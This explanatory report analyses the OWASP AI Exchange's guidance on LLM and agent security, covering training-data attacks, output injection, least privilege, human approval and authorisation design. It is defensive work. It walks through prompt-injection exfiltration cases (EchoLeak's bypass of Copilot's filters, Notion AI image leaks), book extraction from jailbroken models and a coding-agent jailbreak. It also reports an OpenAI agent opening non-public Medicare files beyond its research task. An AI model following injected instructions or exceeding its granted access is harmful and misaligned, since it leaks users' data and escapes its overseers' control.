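The Exchange treats two attacks on training data separately from ordinary disclosure. In model inversion, an attacker adjusts an input over many queries to increase the model's confidence, until the input resembles a training record. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and uses the model's confidence to judge whether it was in the training set. Membership inference matters only when membership is sensitive, as in the Exchange's example of a training set of criminals, where membership reveals that someone has been convicted or accused.

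The October copy of the OWASP AI Exchange rates both as "typically low to zero risks" for generative AI. That row gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a single document has little influence on a model trained on a large part of the internet. However, the November entry on these attacks says that models with more parameters can memorise more detail, and it recommends small models as a defence. LLMs are among the largest models, so their size suggests a higher risk.

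Other organisations disagree about the rating. IBM's *Membership inference attack risk for AI* (2025) labels the risk "amplified by generative AI". *Model inversion*, a page from the security certification body HITRUST, applies model inversion only to predictive models. Neither source gives a measurement to support its classification. HITRUST also takes one of its definitions from the Exchange, so its agreement with the Exchange isn't independent support.

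Jamie Hayes and colleagues, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), tested a strong attack on language models with up to about a billion parameters. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Under practical conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and many of the attack's classifications of individual documents were so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss.

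This supports a rating of "low", but not "zero", for large pre-trained models. It doesn't justify the same rating for a company that fine-tunes a model on, say, 2,000 patient letters over several passes. The Exchange says that overfitting, where a model stores details of individual training records, makes both attacks easier, and repeated training on a small dataset is a common cause.

The evidence on memorised text is much more worrying. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% from Grok 3, both without a jailbreak. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96%, while GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before refusing to continue. These models are now old, and a famous novel appears on the web many times, so the percentages don't measure how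 often a model would repeat a private letter that appeared only once in its training data. They do show that a commercial model can store long passages and that its safeguards may not prevent it from reproducing them.

This result doesn't contradict the Exchange's rating, because the Exchange treats memorised output as disclosure, which it considers more likely with generative AI than with other AI. Separating the two is reasonable, since asking a model to continue a text is different from testing its confidence in a record. But someone who wants to know whether training data is safe in an LLM could easily read only the "low to zero" row and miss the disclosure risk.

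### Output that carries an attack

The Exchange calls the other kind of dangerous output "output contains conventional injection". The usual example is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to deliver the attacker's code to other visitors. Suppose a shop uses an LLM to summarise customer reviews. An attacker posts a review with instructions that lead the model to include a script in its summary. If the shop inserts the summary directly into its web page, each visitor's browser runs the script as if the shop had written it, and the script may be able to act in the visitor's account.

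The control is to encode the model's output. The shop's software replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with codes that only display them, so `<` becomes `&lt;`. The visitor then sees the script as text, and the browser doesn't run it. The technique is old, and the OWASP AI Exchange covers it in one sentence with a pointer to general guidance. Developers who always encode strangers' comments may forget to encode their own model's output, even though strangers can influence that too. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user.

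Encoding model output is more dependable than anything developers can do to the input, because browser and database languages have exact rules that separate instructions from data. Prompts have no equivalent of a parameterised query, but a program can still use one when it puts a name supplied by an LLM into a database command.

The right encoding depends on where the text goes, and the Top 10 entry is more useful than the Exchange on this point. It covers web pages, database queries, file paths, email templates and operating system commands. It also describes a user asking an LLM to write a query that deletes every table in a database, which the application then runs. Encoding can't prevent this because the whole query is harmful and there is no smuggled code to neutralize. The application has to check what the query does or use a database account that can't delete tables.

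Improper output handling ranks low in the 2026 Top 10, which OWASP (2026) says draws on thousands of real incidents. The control is still worth applying, since most web frameworks already include encoding and it takes very little effort.

### The lethal trifecta and the image link

An attacker can combine the two kinds of dangerous output by making the model produce output that sends sensitive data to the attacker. The OWASP AI Exchange credits Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security, with the "lethal trifecta", his name for the three conditions this attack needs. The attacker must be able to get content into the model's input during the session of a user with access to the data. The model, or an agent connected to it, must be able to reach the data. The system must also have some way to send the data to the attacker. A developer can prevent this kind of theft by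 removing any one of these conditions, without having to detect every injection.

The Exchange applies this reasoning in an example about risk analysis. An agent that uses an LLM is in theory open to indirect injection. But the October copy concludes that the risk "does not have to be treated" if the company worries only about leaks and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. The logic is sound, but the example mentions only email as a way to send data. A developer might look through the agent's tools, find nothing that sends messages, and decide the system is safe.

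A chat window that displays images can send data without any such tool. To show an image from another website, the browser requests it from the address in the model's output. If an injection made the model put a secret in that address, the website's owner receives the secret. A link works similarly, but the user has to click it. Encoding the output for a web page may not prevent this, because many chat programs use Markdown, a formatting language that can specify an image without any of the characters that the encoding changes.

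This happened in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using a person's emails and files. The attacker only had to send the victim an email with hidden instructions, and the victim didn't need to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and produce an image address containing private data. Microsoft had an injection detector, a filter for outside links and a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The researchers got past all three. They got around the list by using a Microsoft service that was on it and would forward the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

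In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor reported a similar attack on Notion AI, an assistant in a note-taking program. Hidden text in an uploaded document made the assistant add an image to the user's page. Notion asked the user to approve the edit, but the browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked even if the user rejected the edit.

The Exchange does warn about image links later in the same risk analysis, and its passage on RAG says that a rendered link can be enough to complete the trifecta. The November copy of the OWASP AI Exchange includes such links because a web request "executes" the data, although it describes them as not being injection in the classic sense. The example is therefore at fault. It should tell developers to look for anything that causes a network request, including link previews and supposedly read-only tools such as web search, which sends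 its query to someone.

With that correction, the exemption still applies to some systems. If an assistant has no network tools and shows one employee plain text, without images or clickable links, an injection has no automatic way to send data out. The employee could still paste the answer into an email, and the injection could still make the answer false, so the company has to be sure that leakage is its only concern. It also has to repeat the analysis when the product changes, because a routine update that lets the chat window show images would give an injection an automatic way to send data out.

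## AI agents, tool use and least privilege

When a model's output can trigger actions, a successful prompt injection can trigger them too, as well as mislead a reader or leak a secret. The 28 August 2026 copy of the OWASP AI Exchange defines agentic AI as systems in which a model's output can specify actions without a person approving each one. Agents usually act through tools, which are functions that do things such as search a mailbox or make a payment. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software runs the tool.

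### From a door-opening camera to a planning loop

This definition covers even an AI camera that opens a door. The editors call such a camera "mildly" agentic because it performs actions. A "fairly" agentic system also plans, and a "quite" agentic one also runs in loops. A "very" agentic system does all of this without human intervention.

The editors say that capability, autonomy and impact increase along this spectrum, but the three don't always rise together. A camera that opens a prison gate is only mildly agentic, yet it could do far more harm than a fully autonomous program that sorts holiday photos. The Exchange also lists questions for developers, which are more useful than the four grades. The questions cover what harm the actions could cause, whether untrusted data enters the system, whether the system keeps a memory, and whether its actions can send data out.

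Because the definition depends on approval, a single setting can turn a coding assistant into an agent without any change to the model. An assistant that needs the user's approval before every command falls outside the definition until the user chooses "always allow".

### One threat landscape or two?

The August copy of the OWASP AI Exchange describes its material on agents as "not a separate threat landscape". Agents are AI systems, so the existing threats and controls apply to them. For example, the editors classify goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, as an impact. The attacker causes it through prompt injection or a related route, so a team that knows how to deal with injection doesn't have to learn a new attack.

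However, the same edition has entries that apply only to agents. One is forging messages between agents, and another is agent escape, in which an autonomous agent operates outside its security boundary. It may call a tool without authorisation, access a system outside its scope or go beyond its assigned task. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes this from a jailbreak, which may leave the agent inside the boundary.

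In the entry's example, a user jailbreaks a coding agent over eight messages by making exploratory system commands seem normal. Monitoring flags the conversation for human review at the fifth message. At the eighth, the agent tries to list files that it would have refused to look at earlier. The jailbreak has worked, but the agent runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment) that blocks access outside one directory, so the agent doesn't escape.

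Agent escape fits oddly in a list of threats. Like goal hijacking, it follows an injection, a jailbreak or a mistake by the model, so the editors could have called it an impact too. The security matrix has no row for it, even though the overview of agents refers readers to the matrix for the full picture. The "not separate" position therefore works well for the causes of attacks, but it has left the Exchange without a consistent way to classify what agents do afterwards.

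OWASP made the opposite choice in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes three of the entries as agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning. The Exchange has counterparts to all three under prompt injection, least model privilege and the manipulation of augmentation data.

The best argument for a separate list is that agents make permissions harder to decide. NHIMG, a site about the identities and access rights of software, says least privilege is difficult to define when an agent chooses its own path. An administrator can review an account's permissions in advance, but the agent may combine them unexpectedly halfway through a task. NHIMG concludes that permissions have to be decided at the moment of use.

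The agentic list also includes a principle called "least agency", which ai-era.pages.dev's *Least Agency Principle* defines as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. For example, two agents might have the same right to issue refunds, but one proposes each refund to a clerk while the other works through the queue overnight on its own. The two are equivalent under least privilege, but under least agency the first is preferable unless the task requires the second agent's greater autonomy.

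The Exchange already covers most of the idea of least agency. Its definition of excessive agency includes too much autonomy, and its oversight control assigns different levels of human involvement to different actions. But a developer has to combine two controls to get what least agency expresses as a single principle. The two approaches are also more compatible than they look, since OWASP's separate guide to agentic threats relies on the Exchange for related matters.

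### Why the limits belong outside the model

Least model privilege means minimising what a model can do or access, in case someone manipulates it or it makes a mistake. The argument for it is that injection will sometimes succeed and that models also make harmful mistakes without an attacker. Software outside the model has to enforce the limits because a model may not follow the rules in its prompt.

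Some attacks still succeed against the best models in the tests described earlier, which supports the first premise. The premise matters less for an agent that reads only documents its own company wrote, because few attackers can reach such an agent.

The second premise still applies to that agent. The OWASP AI Exchange lists poor training data, outdated models and engineering mistakes among the causes of unwanted behaviour, so there would be a case for limiting privileges even if someone solved prompt injection completely.

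The third premise follows from the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data, described earlier. The Exchange therefore advises against relying on instructions to a model for access control. It warns that developers are tempted to do this when an agent connects many systems, because writing a sentence in a prompt is easier than reconciling several sets of permissions.

The conclusion applies to any limit that a company can't allow to be broken, provided someone can state it precisely. Software can enforce "no payment above £500" but not "use good judgement with upset customers", which still depends on alignment.

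Some of the recommended outside controls also contain language models. One reads the user's request and sets the agent's permissions, while another checks whether a proposed action matches what the user wanted. The first is easier to protect because it can run before any outside text arrives, whereas the action the second has to check may include text that an attacker wrote.

### An email summariser in seven layers

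The Exchange arranges its defences against prompt injection in seven layers, and several of its examples involve an email summariser. Suppose an employee's summariser reads a message with hidden instructions. They tell it to forward her latest contract to an outside address and to report that a supplier has new bank details. The August copy of the OWASP AI Exchange would deal with the message as follows:

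1. **Model alignment.** The model may recognise the hidden text as an attack and ignore it. The stated flaw is that models remain easy to mislead.
2. **Input and output handling.** A filter may remove the text or block the message. Attackers keep finding ways around filters, which also produce false alarms.
3. **Human oversight.** The software asks the employee before it forwards the contract, and she refuses because she doesn't recognise the address. Approval costs time, people may lack the knowledge to judge a request, and they tire of checking when most requests are harmless.
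4. **Automated oversight.** A rule detects that a summariser is trying to send mail, and it stops the agent or raises an alert. The stated flaw is that this works only after the bad behaviour has begun.
5. **The user's rights.** The agent has only the employee's own rights, so it can't open her colleagues' mail. But she may forward her own contract, so the agent can too. The stated flaw is that users often have far more rights than an agent needs.
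6. **Rights for the task.** The agent can read mail but not send it, so the forwarding fails whatever the model decides. Developers don't always know the task in advance, however, and may grant enough rights for the most demanding case. If several agents share the work, some of them will have rights they don't need.
7. **Rights for the moment.** One agent coordinates the work and another writes the summary. The second has no access to the mail server, so the hidden instructions reach a model that can't fetch or send anything.

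The Exchange lists no flaw for the seventh layer, but the layer has at least one. The summary that the coordinating agent receives may still contain the attacker's instructions. Elsewhere, the Exchange does tell developers to treat the output of such helper agents as untrusted.

None of the last three layers stops the false report about the bank details, because a model needs no special rights to write a false sentence. The OWASP AI Exchange's entry on least model privilege wrongly suggests that read-only access helps keep misinformation out of summaries. The company would need a separate safeguard, such as phoning the supplier before changing payment details.

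The criticism of automated oversight is also a little too harsh. According to the entry on oversight, the software can inspect a tool call before it runs. It can then block the forwarding as reliably as a permission would, if someone has written the right rule.

Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If 2% of attacks get past alignment and a filter misses 5% of those, only 0.1% get past both. But a filter that is itself a language model may fail on the same messages as the model it protects, and in the worst case the full 2% would still get through. A permission check doesn't interpret the message, so the wording of an attack can't change its result.

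### Human approval and fatigue

The Exchange sorts an agent's actions into four tiers. Some run freely, some notify the user and allow them to cancel, some wait for the user's active approval, and some can't start unless a person triggers them. The software around the agent has to enforce the approval step, because a manipulated model could fail to follow an instruction to get approval first.

For high-risk actions, the August copy of the OWASP AI Exchange recommends a token that ties each approval to the approver, the exact details of the action and an expiry time. An agent with approval to pay £200 to one account then can't use that approval to pay £2,000 to another. The approval screen should also filter out any urgency that the agent adds to its request. For critical actions, the company should require several approvers from different roles.

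These measures don't solve approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious. On average, the user would see a malicious request once every 100 working days, after approving about 5,000 harmless ones.

The Exchange suggests flagging sessions with unusually high approval rates. But in this example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98% of requests, so a high rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or always clicks "yes". A company would learn more by planting fake malicious requests and measuring how often reviewers reject them. The Exchange also recommends grouping low-impact requests so that people see fewer of them, and testing human oversight with sequences designed to cause fatigue.

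### How the authorisation design works

The OWASP AI Exchange also sets out a detailed design for controlling what agents may do. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise this week's billing complaints and email the summary to her manager.

The agent starts with no permissions ("deny by default"). The system gives it a token to read billing complaints and send an email to the manager. The token applies only to this employee, this agent and this task, and it expires when the task ends or runs out of time.

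Each time the agent calls a tool, a gateway intercepts the call, checks its format and sends it to a separate policy engine. The engine decides whether to allow the call based on the agent's identity, the action, the data involved, the task and the trustworthiness of what the agent has read. The agent receives only the decision, not the rules, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to look for gaps in them.

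The engine also keeps a record of the whole session, because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. If a rule allows refunds of up to £100 each, an agent could issue 40 refunds of £90 and give away £3,600. A limit on the session's total would prevent this.

If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the design requires that the second receive no more rights than the first has. This also protects against a weak agent that tricks a powerful one into acting for it, since the powerful agent has to use the rights that came with the request instead of its own.

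When untrusted data enters, the system removes the agent's ability to change records, read sensitive data or send anything out. In this example, that would stop the agent from finishing, because the customers' complaints are untrusted and the agent still has to email the manager. The Exchange acknowledges that developers have to weigh such restrictions against whether the task remains possible. The employee could approve the email, or ordinary code could send the summary to the address she gave at the start, so that the agent can't choose the recipient.

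Sandboxing adds a further barrier in case the agent runs harmful code. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving each agent its own container or small virtual machine, which can connect only to the network addresses its task requires. The passwords for its tools stay outside the sandbox, and the system destroys temporary data when the task ends.

### What the design costs and what it misses

The OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that authorisation defines "what is permitted, not what is wise". The agent in the example could send the manager a false summary without breaking any rule. It also notes that a sandbox can't stop data from leaving through a service the agent is allowed to use, and that agents may still affect each other through a shared model or credential service.

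Checking every action adds some delay, but if each check takes 20 milliseconds, 200 tool calls add four seconds, which is minor for most tasks. An outage of the policy engine is more serious. According to one passage, developers should block all actions during an outage, but according to a later one, they can choose whether to block or allow them. Blocking is the safer default, though a hospital or power company might need a manual procedure to fall back on.

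The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid. A company can give one general agent every permission, which is easy but dangerous, or build many narrow agents, some of which will fail because they lack a permission they need. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends at least using separate agents for the most dangerous permissions. But users then have to choose the right agent, and they have a reason to pick a powerful one because it is less likely to fail.

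Running code is the hardest case, since much of a coding agent's value comes from its ability to do things nobody planned for. The editors suggest replacing free code execution with a limited set of functions, removing dangerous commands, or isolating the code from the network. An agent that needs to download software packages can't work in complete isolation, so its developers would have to allow access to particular package sites and accept some risk from them.

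### Rules for combining data and actions

Meta proposed a simpler rule in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two, which the OWASP AI Exchange now includes. Until models can reliably refuse injected instructions, a session should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three has to work under human supervision.

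The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes that send no data to anyone, such as deleting files. A developer can apply it to a sketch of a system before writing any code. It still allows some harm under each permitted pair:

| Permitted pair | Example | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | A summariser that only displays text | An attacker makes the summary false |
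| Private data and actions | An agent that pays invoices from an internal list | The model pays the wrong amount by mistake |
| Untrusted input and actions | A web research agent that posts its findings publicly | An attacker makes it post something abusive |

Counting properties by session can also miss stored injection. An agent could read a malicious web page in one session and save a note to its memory, then read that note in another session where it has access to private data and email. Each session appears to have only two properties unless the developer treats the saved note as untrustworthy input.

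CaMeL, a research design that the Exchange also recommends, controls what happens to each piece of data. It turns the user's request into code that runs in a sandbox, and it labels values with how the program may use them. In the summariser example, the user's request contains no step for forwarding a contract, so hidden text in an email can't add one. If another task included sending mail, a policy could still block a recipient's address taken from an untrusted message.

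This comes closer than input segregation to the parameterised query discussed earlier, because code enforces the separation. The drawback is that some tasks, such as working through an emailed to-do list, depend on instructions the agent hasn't read yet. CaMeL also can't ensure that a summary is true if the model writing it has read false information.

Tool-boundary firewalls are a lighter option that puts a filter on each side of a tool. The input filter limits the private information the agent passes to the tool, and the output filter cleans what the tool returns. The output filter has the same weakness as other injection filters, because it has to recognise an attack. The input filter can limit a leak even when the injection has worked.

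The Exchange gives no success rates for CaMeL or the firewalls, so its text alone doesn't show how much security each adds or how many tasks each prevents an agent from completing. The firewalls are particularly vulnerable to attackers who adapt, who can keep rewording a message until the filter misses it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model was researching public healthcare costs. The portal offers health statistics to anyone, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent also opened non-public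 files.

OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Investigators had not confirmed his claim when Novaknown reported the dispute on 24 September. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had accessed personal records. Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

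OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It presents this as the models' own behaviour, so the case appears to support the premise that models can cause harm without an attacker.

The breach fits the Exchange's definition of agent escape, which includes accessing systems outside an agent's scope. Research into healthcare costs didn't entitle the agent to non-public files. But the definition also refers to the agent's security boundary, and this case involved both OpenAI's limits on its agent and the portal's limits on its visitors. If the agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions, this was an escape in the strictest sense. If OpenAI had given it open internet access, the agent may have broken only the portal's limits, and OpenAI's main failure was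 granting too much access.

The difference affects which control would have helped. The Exchange's standard answer to excessive network access is a list of permitted websites, but for this task the list would reasonably include a public statistics portal. Stopping the agent there would have required OpenAI to check individual requests or the portal to refuse them.
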